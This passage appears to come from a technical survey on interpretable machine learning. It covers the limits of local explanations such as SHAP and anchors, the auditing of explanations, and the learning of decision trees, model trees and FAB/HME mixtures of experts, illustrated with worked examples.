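Anchors behave in much the same way. An anchor with 95% precision allows 5% of its region to have other labels. Any finite set of inputs fits into boxes that take up less space than that, so a deep enough tree can give those inputs any labels. Anchors are informative for trees of bounded depth, and for trees of any depth if their precision is exactly 1, because every input in the region then has the same label. The standard method can't guarantee a precision of 1 because it estimates precision from samples.

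A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different label, such as the same loan applicant with a higher income. If it is certain to be the nearest such input to $x_0$, then every nearer input has the same label as $x_0$, which is informative even for very complicated models. Practical search methods don't give this guarantee, and without it the counterfactual reveals the label of only one input. It reveals more if the model is a shallow tree, or if the model's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the recipient learns the counterfactual's score. For example, if the label is the sign of the score, the counterfactual scores 0.2 and $L = 2$, then every input within 0.1 of the counterfactual has the counterfactual's label.

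Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explained predictions, because in a rich class one can adjust the model in a separate small region to satisfy each explanation. Overlapping anchors are the exception, since two imperfect ones can together determine the model's predictions throughout a region. People often average SHAP values over a dataset to describe a whole model, but for classes this rich the averages carry no guarantee either.

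### Why it helps to know that there are few cases

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for models that divide their inputs into the cells of a known grid and apply a linear formula in each cell. The prediction and gradient for one input determine the full formula for its cell but reveal nothing about the other cells. One explained prediction per cell therefore reveals the entire model.

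Even the misleading SHAP values from the building are enough. Suppose a manager knows that the model has one linear formula for working days and another for closed days, that the two kinds of day are equally common, and that the features are independent with mean zero. The manager receives SHAP values for our working day and for a closed day with the same readings. Dividing temperature's attribution by its reading of 0.2 gives 0.75 on the working day and 0.25 on the closed day. Let $w$ and $v$ be temperature's coefficients on working and closed days. By Amoukou and Brunel's formula,

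$$\tfrac34 w + \tfrac14 v = 0.75, \qquad \tfrac14 w + \tfrac34 v = 0.25$$

which gives $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. The same calculation works for the other three features, and the two predictions supply any constant terms. Two explained predictions therefore reveal the whole model, although the first of them gave the largest positive share to server load, which has no effect on working days. An explanation can be informative without being correct when read at face value.

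The model has two linear formulas, and the calendar determines which one applies. This fact about the whole model made the two SHAP lists useful, but neither list contains it. The manager has to get it from somewhere else, such as the developer or the model's structure. This seems to us the most important consequence for the debate about local and global explanations.

How much one explained prediction reveals depends on the number of cases the model uses. The proof for trees of bounded depth K uses samples of roughly $2^K$ inputs, which is 8 for a depth of 3 and over a million for a depth of 20. SHAP is formally informative at both depths, but the definition only classifies explanations as informative or not, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a SHAP list reveals much about a tree with a million leaves.

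*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions with one number per feature can fail to represent even very simple functions that involve a single group of correlated features. Attributions to groups of features can succeed in such cases.

### Do trained models behave like the worst case?

One reason to be wary of carrying these theorems over to practice is that the definition depends only on which patterns remain possible, not on how likely they are. Someone with a 95% anchor can expect a new random input that meets the rule to get the same label 95% of the time. Subtracting the total of a SHAP list from the prediction gives the model's average output. Both are facts about other inputs that the prediction alone doesn't supply. Yet for deep trees, both explanations count as uninformative under the definition, because they exclude nothing for certain on any finite set of inputs. Günther and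 colleagues suggest a version based on high probability as future work.

They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging. In the newsgroup example, LIME drew attention to the header words, but the main evidence was a count over the training data, which didn't rely on LIME.

The other reason is that training doesn't pick functions at random from a huge class, and trained models may be much better behaved than the ones in the proofs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on this. It starts with its own theorem about methods whose attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slopes along a straight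 path from a reference input to the actual one.

A user might want to decide from such an attribution whether the output rises or falls with a feature near $x_0$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, no decision rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between hits and false alarms than guessing. For any behaviour near $x_0$ and any attribution, some model has both, because its behaviour elsewhere can be chosen to produce that attribution. In the earlier building example, changing the closed-day formula reduced temperature's attribution on working days to zero without changing any working-day forecast.

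The problem can occur even in a simple class of models. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with background data that has mean zero and a mean square of 0.6. The slope is $2a - 1$, while the SHAP value is $0.4a - 1$. They have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which has a probability of about 30% if $a$ follows a standard normal distribution. For a family of curves like this one, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is between a quarter and a half.

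Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test inputs per network. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks had learned quite simple functions, which would fit the theory of Günther and colleagues well.

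We discount the first task somewhat because it treats a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. This fails even for a linear formula. SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the feature's difference from its average, so a below-average feature gets a negative attribution when the coefficient is positive. This may also be why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference input set every feature to its minimum rather than its average. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of interpreting SHAP values, but weaker evidence that the values contain nothing useful about trained networks.

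Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Suppose its output can't change faster than its inputs, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect 92% of the time for one feature. For ten features together, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. Kernel SHAP would use about five times as many model evaluations to cover all 1,022 partial subsets of ten features with 100 background rows. But the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, and this approach answers only the question the user asked.

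### Checking explanations without access to the model

All of this assumes an honest provider. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether outsiders could catch a dishonest one. In their example, a company screens job applicants and gives each one a decision and an explanation, which consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model inside that region. An auditor, or a group of applicants, pools these records but can't run the model. The auditor tests each rule on other applicants who fall in its region and estimates how many explanations are wrong too often.

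This requires records of other applicants in the region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of all inputs, the number of records the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that about this many records are enough and that an audit with fewer can fail. The best anchor for the building covers 1/32 of inputs, so 3,200 records would put about 100 of them inside it. An anchor with ten independent conditions, each met by a quarter of inputs, covers less than one input in a million.

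Accurate explanations may have to be this narrow. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the middle sphere has one label and the other two have the opposite label. A linear rule that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of that region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is less than one input in a billion with 20 features.

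This analysis doesn't cover SHAP because SHAP doesn't specify a region where its attributions should hold. An auditor who sees the scores could check that the prediction minus the attributions gives the same average for every applicant, but a dishonest provider can easily pass this check.

For a model that divides its inputs into cases, the natural region is the whole case. If a provider discloses the cases and the smallest one contains 5% of inputs, then $\lambda$ is 0.05 however many features there are, and auditors could check the rules with an ordinary number of records. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex, high-dimensional models need more access to the model itself. They also stress that passing this test doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, since a rule can match the model and still mislead.

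### Are global explanations harder to compute?

Bassan and colleagues showed that explaining a whole model can take more or less computation than explaining one output, depending on the type of model and on what counts as an explanation. Most of the results concern sufficient subsets (their "sufficient reasons"), which are sets of features whose values, once fixed, determine the output.

Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they are over 40, have a high income and have high debt. It approves applicants with a high income and low debt and rejects everyone else. For an applicant with a low income, income alone is a sufficient subset, because the lender rejects them whatever their age and debt. The smallest subset that is sufficient for every applicant is income and debt.

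A single prediction can have many minimal sufficient subsets, which are sufficient subsets that stop being sufficient if any feature is dropped. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. For an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 conditions form a minimal sufficient subset, so there are 184,756 of them. Bassan and colleagues proved in 2024 that a whole model has only one minimal sufficient subset. This is why, for decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient subset is easier for a whole model than for a single prediction.

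Linear models go the other way. For one input, a computer can work out each feature's exact contribution and keep the largest. Globally, a feature matters if some combination of the others brings the total close enough to the threshold for that feature to tip the decision. Searching for such a combination is closely related to subset-sum, a well-known hard problem. Other tasks give yet other patterns:

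| Task | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient subset | Local is easier | Global is easier | Global is easier |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | Equally hard | Global is easier | Global is easier |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | Both are easy | Both are easy | Local is easier |
| Count how often a subset preserves the output | Equally hard | Both are easy | Equally hard |

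"Easier" is relative. For neural networks, even the global version of the first task is coNP-complete.

A strict global subset is often useless in practice, because it has to include every feature that ever matters. In the building, that means all five. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore relax the requirement. They fix the features in a subset, redraw the others at random, and ask how often the output stays the same. The global version averages this probability over all inputs. For the lender with three facts, if every combination is equally likely, the probabilities are:

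| Fixed features | One applicant with high income and high debt | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Income and debt | 1 | 1 |

For the single applicant, fixing income makes the output less predictable, because a high income makes approval more likely and this applicant was refused. The average, however, never falls when another feature joins the subset, as proved for every model in the 2026 paper. A computer is therefore guaranteed to find a minimal subset if it starts with all the features and removes them one at a time until removing any other would bring the average below a chosen threshold. For one prediction, this procedure can stop before the subset is minimal, because removing two features may be acceptable when removing either one alone isn't.

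The global search takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If a fixed dataset replaces the full range of inputs, the search also takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The corresponding local problems are NP-hard. In the relaxed version, more than one set of features can be minimal. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, income alone and debt alone are both minimal for the lender.

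In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that a fixed dataset covers a negligible part of the possible inputs when there are many features, so the chosen subset of features may miss interactions that the data doesn't show. Their method chooses its own inputs and runs the model on them. It breaks the model's behaviour into components that each depend on a few features, finds the large ones, and uses them to choose at most $k$ features. With high probability, the result is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average. On neural networks, the method found the best subset more often than a one-at-a-time search, especially for larger $k$.

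The method assumes that features are independent and that each takes a limited number of values. Its running time is polynomial in the total number of features and in $(ck/\epsilon)^k$, where $c$ is the largest number of values a feature can take, so it rises steeply with $k$. For yes-or-no features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $(ck/\epsilon)^k$ is 216,000 when $k = 3$ and 10 billion when $k = 5$.

Even the best subset is only a list of features. An applicant who knows only that the lender's decisions depend on income and debt doesn't know whether high debt helps or hurts, or that it makes no difference to someone with a low income.

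## How does a model learn its cases and its rules together?

We wrote the building's two formulas and its switch ourselves. A training procedure has to find both from past examples alone, and each depends on the other. If it already had the cases, it could fit each expert by ordinary regression on the examples in that expert's case. If it already had the experts, it could assign each example to the expert that predicts it best, and the switch would only have to learn those assignments.

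Trying every combination of cases and rules takes too long. With 3,000 examples and 10 numerical features, there are about 30,000 ways to divide the data by comparing one feature with a threshold. Separating five cases takes four such tests, which allows up to $8 \times 10^{17}$ combinations. Each expert can then use any of 1,024 subsets of the features.

Starting from a guess and improving it step by step can also fail. Suppose both of the building's experts start as the averaged formula from earlier, with a coefficient of ½ on every feature. They make identical predictions, so each gets half of the weight of every example, and refitting them returns the same formula even though a perfect model exists. Starting with different experts avoids this failure, but the problem is non-convex, so the search can still reach a solution that no small change improves while a much better one exists elsewhere.

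### Decision trees and greedy splitting

In a decision tree, the expert at each leaf is a constant. The best constant is the majority class or the average output of the examples that reach the leaf, so training only has to find the cases. The standard programs, CART and C4.5, do this greedily. At each node they try every feature and threshold, keep the test that most improves a score, split the examples by that test and repeat the process on each side. They never revisit an earlier split, so training takes little longer than sorting the data.

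Greedy programs usually score a test with a measure such as Gini impurity, which is lower for purer groups, rather than with accuracy. Suppose a node holds 80 repaid loans and 20 defaults, and a test separates 40 of the repaid loans from everything else. Both sides still have a majority of repaid loans, so the tree makes 20 errors before and after the split, and accuracy can't distinguish this test from a useless one. Gini impurity, multiplied by the number of examples, falls from 32 to about 27.

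Even with a better score, greedy search can miss a split that is useful only in combination with later splits, which is its main weakness. Suppose the building's readings are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and a tree chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the forecast. Average demand is the same on working days and closed days, so splitting on the kind of day removes no variance by itself. Splitting on temperature removes 9%, so the greedy tree starts there, and after a second level of splits it explains 19% of the variance. A tree that splits first on the kind of day, and then splits each kind on one of its active features, explains 38%.

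Researchers disagreed until recently about how much this matters on real data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared CART with provably optimal trees on 109 classification datasets. At equal depth limits of three, four and five, the optimal trees were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate on new data. Without a depth limit, CART did slightly better than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. There is therefore little reason to use an optimal tree for prediction alone, and its main advantage is a smaller size for people who want to read the model.

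Van der Linden and colleagues also tested two common objections to optimal trees. They found that the gap between greedy and optimal trees grew with more data, contrary to the objection that it would close. At a fixed depth, the greedy tree kept failing to match the optimal one. Without a depth limit, it reached the same accuracy but remained larger. They also found that optimal trees overfitted less than greedy trees when their size was properly tuned, contrary to the objection that optimal trees overfit.

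### Rule lists

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule determines the output. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) treats a rule list as a one-sided decision tree, in which every test sends some inputs straight to an answer and passes the rest to the next test. One rule can combine several conditions, such as an age over 70 and chest pain. In a falling rule list, the predicted risk decreases with each rule, so a clinician reading from the top sees the highest-risk patients first.

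The order of the rules in a list affects what each one means. The third rule applies only to inputs that did not match the first two, so someone who quotes it alone may misstate what the model does.

Learning a rule list means searching a huge space, since both the rules and their order can vary. According to Babbar and colleagues, CORELS is the only method that fully optimises rule lists. Exact methods become impractical on large datasets, so the method in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina, 2024) searches a random sample of the data instead. If a highly accurate list exists, this method is guaranteed to find one with accuracy close to the best, and it ran up to about 100 times faster than exact search.

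*Falling Trees* also removes the need to choose between a list and a tree in advance. Its algorithm minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n} + \mu H(T)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $H(T)$ counts the nodes whose two children both split again. A rule list has $H(T) = 0$. With $\mu = 0.01$, each departure from the list shape has to remove at least one error per hundred examples to be worthwhile. A high $\mu$ therefore produces a list and a low one allows a bushier tree. Branching can also be necessary to keep the risks in falling order.

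### Searching for the best tree

Finding the most accurate tree of a given size is NP-hard, but exact methods avoid most of the work by exploiting the structure of trees. Let $V_d(I)$ be the fewest errors that any tree with $d$ levels of tests can make on a set of examples $I$. Once the first test has divided the examples, the two subtrees have no effect on each other, so

$$V_d(I) = \min_{a,\,t}\Big\{V_{d-1}(I_{a \le t}) + V_{d-1}(I_{a > t})\Big\}$$

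where $a$ is the feature in the first test and $t$ is its threshold. Different sequences of tests often lead to the same subset of examples, and the computer can store the answer for that subset and reuse it.

The search can also skip thresholds that cannot improve on the best tree found so far. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* that moving a threshold past $m$ examples changes the fewest possible errors by at most $m$. If one threshold leads to at least 50 errors and the best tree so far makes 30, no threshold within 20 examples of it can lead to fewer than 30.

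The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) reports that exact trees on continuous features are practical only to a depth of three or four. An exact search that runs out of time can also leave a worse tree than a greedy algorithm would have produced, because it may have optimized the left side and barely started on the right. The paper's method starts close to the greedy tree, solves the bottom two levels exactly, and gradually allows more departures from the greedy choices higher up. A user can stop it at any point and have a reasonable tree, and with enough time it finds the optimal one.

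Other methods give up the guarantee. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy choices reduce performance most near the root, which makes sense because a split near the leaves affects few later splits. Their method, SPLIT, searches all combinations of splits in the upper levels on the assumption that a greedy program will complete the tree, then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it took about 10 seconds, while an exact method took about 1,000, with almost no loss in performance. They also prove that greedy search has no worst-case guarantee, since for any depth limit there are data on which SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate but a purely greedy tree is barely more accurate than random guessing.

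Zou and colleagues take a similar approach to much larger problems. They search for the best root split, using CART to estimate how good the subtrees below it will be, then move down the tree and repeat. With this method they built trees of depth eight on datasets with up to 60 million examples. On their eight medium and large datasets, the trees were on average 3.66 percentage points more accurate than CART's. On 42 small datasets, they could compare trees of depth three with the true optimum, and the average gap in training accuracy was 0.58%. The deeper trees are harder to read, however, since a tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves.

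Many trees can score almost as well as the optimal one. A variant of SPLIT collects every tree it can find whose score, which combines errors with a penalty per leaf, is close to the best. For the bicycle data it returned 380 trees, and an exact check confirmed that 370 of them were within 0.01 of the optimum. These trees can use different features and thresholds, so the cases in a printed tree may be one of hundreds of nearly equivalent ways to divide the data rather than the only correct one.

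### Model trees: a formula in each leaf

A tree that predicts a constant in each leaf needs many leaves to approximate even a simple slope. A model tree puts a linear formula in each leaf, so two leaves are enough to represent the building exactly. In *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees*, Roselli and Frank (2025) trace the idea to M5, a 1992 regression method, and to logistic model trees, which extended it to classification. Both methods grow the tree greedily.

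In a model tree, the usefulness of a split depends on what the leaves can express. With constant leaves, splitting the building's data on the calendar was useless at first. With linear leaves, it is the best possible split, because using a separate formula for each kind of day instead of one for all days reduces the unexplained variance from half of the total to zero. A learner that ranks splits by the spread of the outputs, without fitting the formulas, would therefore not choose the calendar, even though the calendar alone determines which formula applies.

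Fitting the formulas before ranking every split takes a lot of computation. A computer can score a constant leaf by counting classes, but a leaf with a fitted model needs its own numerical optimisation, and an exact search may consider an enormous number of leaves. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) reduces this computation by stopping some optimisations early. A partly finished fit gives a bound on how good the leaf could become, and the search abandons the leaf if that bound is too poor.

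Roselli and Frank gave the whole problem, splits and formulas together, to a general-purpose optimisation program. They allowed at most three splits and one hour per run. With one split, the program usually found the provably best model. With two or three, it ran out of time in almost every run, even though the datasets were small, with 100 to 5,300 examples each. In some of those runs, it had not even shown that its answer was within 100% of the optimum.

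None of the unfinished trees had more than four leaves, while M5's trees had more than ten on seven of the 20 regression datasets and as many as 100 on one. The unfinished trees still had the lowest error of the tree methods on nine of those datasets, counting ties. They did less well at classification, where they came first on three of 25 datasets and the greedy logistic model trees came first on ten.

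One of their experiments suggests a way to use expert knowledge that takes less computation. For a dataset on car fuel consumption, Roselli and Frank allowed splits only on categories such as the number of cylinders, and let the formulas use only measurements such as weight and horsepower. The program then solved trees with three splits in 16 seconds on average. Larger trees of this kind, with about seven leaves, reduced the error from 0.39 to 0.33, where 1 is the error from always guessing a typical value. This is a single dataset, but many practical problems have a similarly obvious division between variables. In the building example, the model would use the calendar only for the switch.

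### Mixtures of experts

The methods so far assign each example to exactly one case. A mixture of experts assigns it to every case by degrees, which lets training improve the cases and the formulas gradually instead of jumping from one division to another. In the hierarchical version, which Jordan and Jacobs introduced in 1994, gates form a tree with an expert at the end of each path. Bishop and Svensén (2003), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*, describe the standard gate as a probability that depends on a weighted sum of all the features:

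$$P(\text{left} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v^\top x}}$$

Multiplying the probabilities along the path to expert $j$ gives its weight $\pi_j(x)$. The whole model is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x)\,\mathcal{N}\big(y \mid w_j^\top x,\ \sigma_j^2\big)$$

which says that the output follows a bell curve around expert $j$'s linear formula with probability $\pi_j(x)$.

Training uses expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between the two easy problems from the start of this section.

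1. The E-step keeps the experts and gates fixed, and works out how likely it is that each expert produced each example.
2. The M-step keeps these shares fixed, refits each expert by a regression that weights the examples by their shares, and refits the gates to predict the shares from the inputs.

Suppose the true demand on our working day is 0.3, two half-trained experts predict 0.4 and 1.0, and the gate gives them equal weight. If both experts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the E-step assigns 94% of the example to the first and 6% to the second. This day will therefore strongly affect the first expert's next fit and barely affect the second's. The E-step uses the true output to compute this split, but a finished model has only the inputs, so the gates have to learn to predict the split from those.

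EM has three problems here. It reaches only a local optimum, so Bishop and Svensén restart their own, related procedure several times from random starting points. The likelihood it maximises can also become infinite when an expert collapses onto a single example and fits it perfectly. Extra experts never make the best achievable fit worse, so the likelihood can't be used to decide when to stop adding them. Bishop and Svensén deal with the last two problems by placing a prior distribution over the parameters and maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values. Users can compare trees of different sizes with this bound.

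### FAB/HME, the algorithm behind NEC's method

*Piecewise Sparse Linear Classification via Factorized Asymptotic Bayesian Inference* (Fujimaki, Yamaguchi and Eto, 2016) identifies the core algorithm of NEC's Heterogeneous Mixture Learning as FAB/HME, short for factorized asymptotic Bayesian inference for hierarchical mixtures of experts. Eto, Fujimaki and colleagues developed FAB/HME in *Fully-Automatic Bayesian Piecewise Sparse Linear Models* (2014) to choose the number of cases and the features in each formula during a single training run. The details below follow *Distributed Bayesian Piecewise Sparse Linear Models* (Asahara and Fujimaki, 2017), which restates the algorithm.

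The first change from an ordinary mixture is the gate. In place of a weighted sum of all the features, gate $i$ tests one feature $\gamma_i$ against one threshold $t_i$:

$$P(\text{left} \mid x) = \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if } x_{\gamma_i} < t_i \\ 1 - g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $g_i = 0.9$, an input below the threshold goes left with probability 0.9 and an input above it with probability 0.1. The gate is still soft during training, but a person can read its condition as easily as a test in a decision tree.

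The experts are linear formulas, or logistic ones for classification, in which most coefficients are exactly zero. To decide how many experts to keep and how many coefficients each should have, the algorithm maximises the factorized information criterion (FIC), an approximation of the log marginal likelihood that becomes accurate as the data grow. Let $q_j^{(n)}$ be expert $j$'s share of example $n$, and let $N_j$ be the total of these shares, which is the effective number of examples the expert has. Leaving out a scaling factor that is constant within each linear expert, the criterion is

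$$\text{FIC} = \max_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y, \zeta \mid x, \theta)\big] + H(q) - \sum_i \frac{D_i^{\text{gate}}}{2} \log N_i^{\text{gate}} - \sum_j \frac{D_j}{2} \log N_j \Big\}$$

The first term measures fit as the expected log-probability of the outputs and of the assignments $\zeta$ of examples to experts, given the model's parameters $\theta$. The second term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the shares, which is high when they are spread over several experts. It prevents the algorithm from committing an example to one expert without good evidence. The third term is a penalty for each gate, where $D_i^{\text{gate}}$ is the gate's number of parameters and $N_i^{\text{gate}}$ is the effective number of examples that pass through it. The fourth term is a penalty for each expert, where $D_j$ is the expert's number of non-zero coefficients.

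These penalties limit how far the model grows. An expert with five coefficients and 600 examples has a penalty of $\frac52 \ln 600 = 16.0$. Splitting its case in two gives two experts with 300 examples each, and their penalties total 28.5. The split is worthwhile only if it improves the rest of the criterion by more than 12.5 plus the penalty for the new gate.

### How experts disappear

The costs also change the E-step. The logarithm is a concave function, so its tangent at the previous value $N_j^{\text{old}}$ lies above it everywhere else:

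$$\log N_j \le \log N_j^{\text{old}} + \frac{N_j - N_j^{\text{old}}}{N_j^{\text{old}}}$$

If the algorithm uses this upper bound in place of the logarithm, giving one more example to expert $j$ costs $D_j / (2N_j^{\text{old}})$. The new shares are then

$$q_j^{(n)} \propto \pi_j(x^{(n)})\; p\big(y^{(n)} \mid x^{(n)}, \phi_j\big)\; \exp\Big(-\sum_{i \text{ on path } j} \frac{D_i^{\text{gate}}}{2N_i^{\text{gate}}} - \frac{D_j}{2N_j}\Big)$$

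where $\phi_j$ are the expert's parameters and the counts in the exponent come from the previous round. The first two factors are the ordinary E-step. The third reduces the share of any expert that has many coefficients and few examples.

The reduction is small in each round, but it compounds. Suppose two sibling experts with five coefficients each fit the same 100 examples equally well, and the gate above them cannot separate the examples. If they start with effective counts of 40 and 60, the penalty multiplies their shares by 0.939 and 0.959 in the first round. The smaller expert then has fewer examples, so its next penalty is larger. If each round starts from the previous shares, we calculate that the smaller expert's count falls to 34 after ten rounds, 24 after twenty and 8 after thirty.

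When an expert's count falls below a set threshold above zero, a shrinkage step deletes the expert and divides its shares among the rest. The step also deletes any gate that has nothing left to separate. Training can therefore start with far too many experts and remove the surplus as it goes. Shrinkage also removes experts that are collapsing onto a single example, which was a serious problem for ordinary EM.

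We see two reasons for caution about this step. The criterion is accurate for large samples, so it is least reliable for experts with few examples, which are the ones it helps to delete. The threshold also has to be chosen, and Asahara and Fujimaki set it at 3% of the examples in their synthetic tests and 1% in their benchmarks. At 3%, a case that covers 2% of the data is deleted, however different it is from the others. That could matter in fraud screening, where the most important cases may be rare.

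### Choosing the features and the gates

In the M-step, the algorithm refits each gate by trying every feature with a list of candidate thresholds. For each candidate, it adds up the shares of the examples whose side of the threshold agrees with their side of the tree. It divides this sum by the gate's effective number of examples to get $g_i$, then keeps the feature and threshold with the best fit.

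Each expert then needs a small set of features. Since $D_j$ counts non-zero coefficients, an extra feature has to raise the expert's weighted log-likelihood by at least $\frac12 \log N_j$, which is about 3.2 for 600 examples. Testing all subsets would take too long, so FAB/HME uses a greedy method that adds the most helpful feature at each step and removes earlier choices that later ones have made unnecessary. The removals correct some of the mistakes that a search that only added features would keep.

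FAB/HME combines a greedy search for features with an EM-like search for cases. Unlike an exact tree search, it isn't guaranteed to find the best model overall. In return, its leaves can hold linear formulas, and the user doesn't have to fix the number of cases in advance.

### Why the gates have to become hard

Soft gates help during training, but they make the finished model misleading to read. Suppose that the building's gate has $g = 0.9$ for working days. On our working day, the working-day formula gives 0.3 and the closed-day formula gives $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$. If the model averages its experts by their weights, the forecast is

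$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1.4 = 0.41$$

Someone who reads "on working days, add temperature and people" would expect 0.3. But on working days the model actually applies $0.9x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.1x_4$, a formula that no single leaf contains. The discrepancy can be worse in a larger tree, because a path through four gates with $g = 0.9$ carries only 66% of the weight.

FAB/HME avoids this by predicting with only the most probable expert. This makes the model easy to read again, but it no longer predicts the way it was trained, because training optimised a blend of experts. Eto and colleagues therefore add a final step that hardens the gates, so that each input follows exactly one path, and adjusts the model to predict this way. They report that this step significantly improves accuracy. Afterwards, a short list of threshold conditions defines each case, and each forecast comes from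 a single printed formula.

Hardening the gates loses information when an input has more than one right answer. Bishop and Svensén used soft mixtures to work out the joint angles of a robot arm from the position of its hand, where two quite different postures can reach the same point. A soft mixture can give both postures with their probabilities, whereas a model with hard gates can give only one.

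### Does it find the right cases?

The most direct test uses data with a known answer. Eto and colleagues used artificial data from a tree with five experts, and Asahara and Fujimaki later reused the problem. In the later test, FAB/HME started with 32 experts, so it had to delete 27 to match the true tree. The published comparison covers only prediction error and training time, so it doesn't establish whether the remaining experts were the true five. Asahara and Fujimaki also show a run on a simple simulated dataset in which the number of active experts fell to eight by the 20th iteration.

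That run shows that the deletion mechanism works, but it doesn't show that the cases left at the end are the right ones. Even a full recovery of the five-expert tree would be a success under favourable conditions, because the artificial data come from a model of exactly the type that FAB/HME fits, with a true division to find. Real data may have no such division, or many that are almost equally good, as the bicycle data did for decision trees. One recovery also wouldn't show how often the algorithm would fail from other starting points or with noisier data. Eto and colleagues went on to forecast energy demand in a real building, where we have to judge the cases by whether they make sense.

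### Larger datasets and a convex alternative

Asahara and Fujimaki adapted FAB/HME to data too large for one computer. Each worker, a process with its own part of the data, selects features for every expert separately. A feature stays in an expert's formula if at least half the workers chose it, and the final coefficients are averages over the workers. The vote keeps the formulas readable, because averaging alone would keep every feature that any worker chose and fill the formulas with tiny coefficients.

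Requiring a feature to pass on half of the workers also makes up for a weaker test on each one. With 128 workers and 10 million examples, the corrected criterion requires a feature to raise a worker's own log-likelihood by only about 1.06. By our calculation, an irrelevant feature would pass that test by chance about 15% of the time on one worker, but almost never on half of them.

On the five-expert artificial problem, with 100 features and up to 10 million examples, 128 processor cores cut training time by as much as 98.5% compared with the original algorithm on one core. Prediction errors were no worse on the largest datasets.

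The approaches above still depend on a starting point. *Partition-wise Linear Models* (Oiwa and Fujimaki, 2014) removes this dependence by changing the form of the model. It attaches a linear formula to each of a large collection of candidate partitions, such as "working day" or "temperature above average", instead of to each final case. The prediction for an input is the sum of the formulas for all the partitions it belongs to. For the building, one could use $x_3 + x_4$ on every day and add $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ on working days, which gives the same forecasts as before.

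Training adds a penalty that sets every coefficient in an unhelpful partition's formula to zero, so the model chooses its cases as it fits the coefficients. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and the starting point doesn't matter. This guarantee covers only the candidate partitions on the list. The convex penalty is also a substitute for counting partitions directly, so the result may not be the most accurate model with a given number of cases.

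The additive form is also harder to read than FAB/HME, which lists every formula it uses. To find the additive formula for one input, a reader has to identify every partition that contains it and add up their coefficients. Ten overlapping partitions can create up to 1,024 combinations, each with its own formula, although the model lists only ten.

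## What can be read from such a model before it is used?

Eto and colleagues used FAB/HME to forecast the energy demand of a real office building. Training on 3,500 hours of data with 14 features produced a model with five gates and six experts, which fits on one page. Each expert is a formula with 14 coefficients and a constant, and each gate has one feature and one threshold, so a reader has at most 100 items to check, 90 in the formulas and ten in the gates. There are fewer if training has set any coefficients to zero.

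Each hour follows a single path through at most five gates to one expert. For example, one expert handles working hours and another handles Mondays.

In the working-hours expert, the building's current power use has a coefficient of 0.61. If current power is one standard deviation higher and the other features stay the same, the forecast is 0.61 higher, provided the change doesn't move the hour across a gate. Outside working hours, the gates send the hour to a different expert with its own coefficients, so the 0.61 doesn't apply then.

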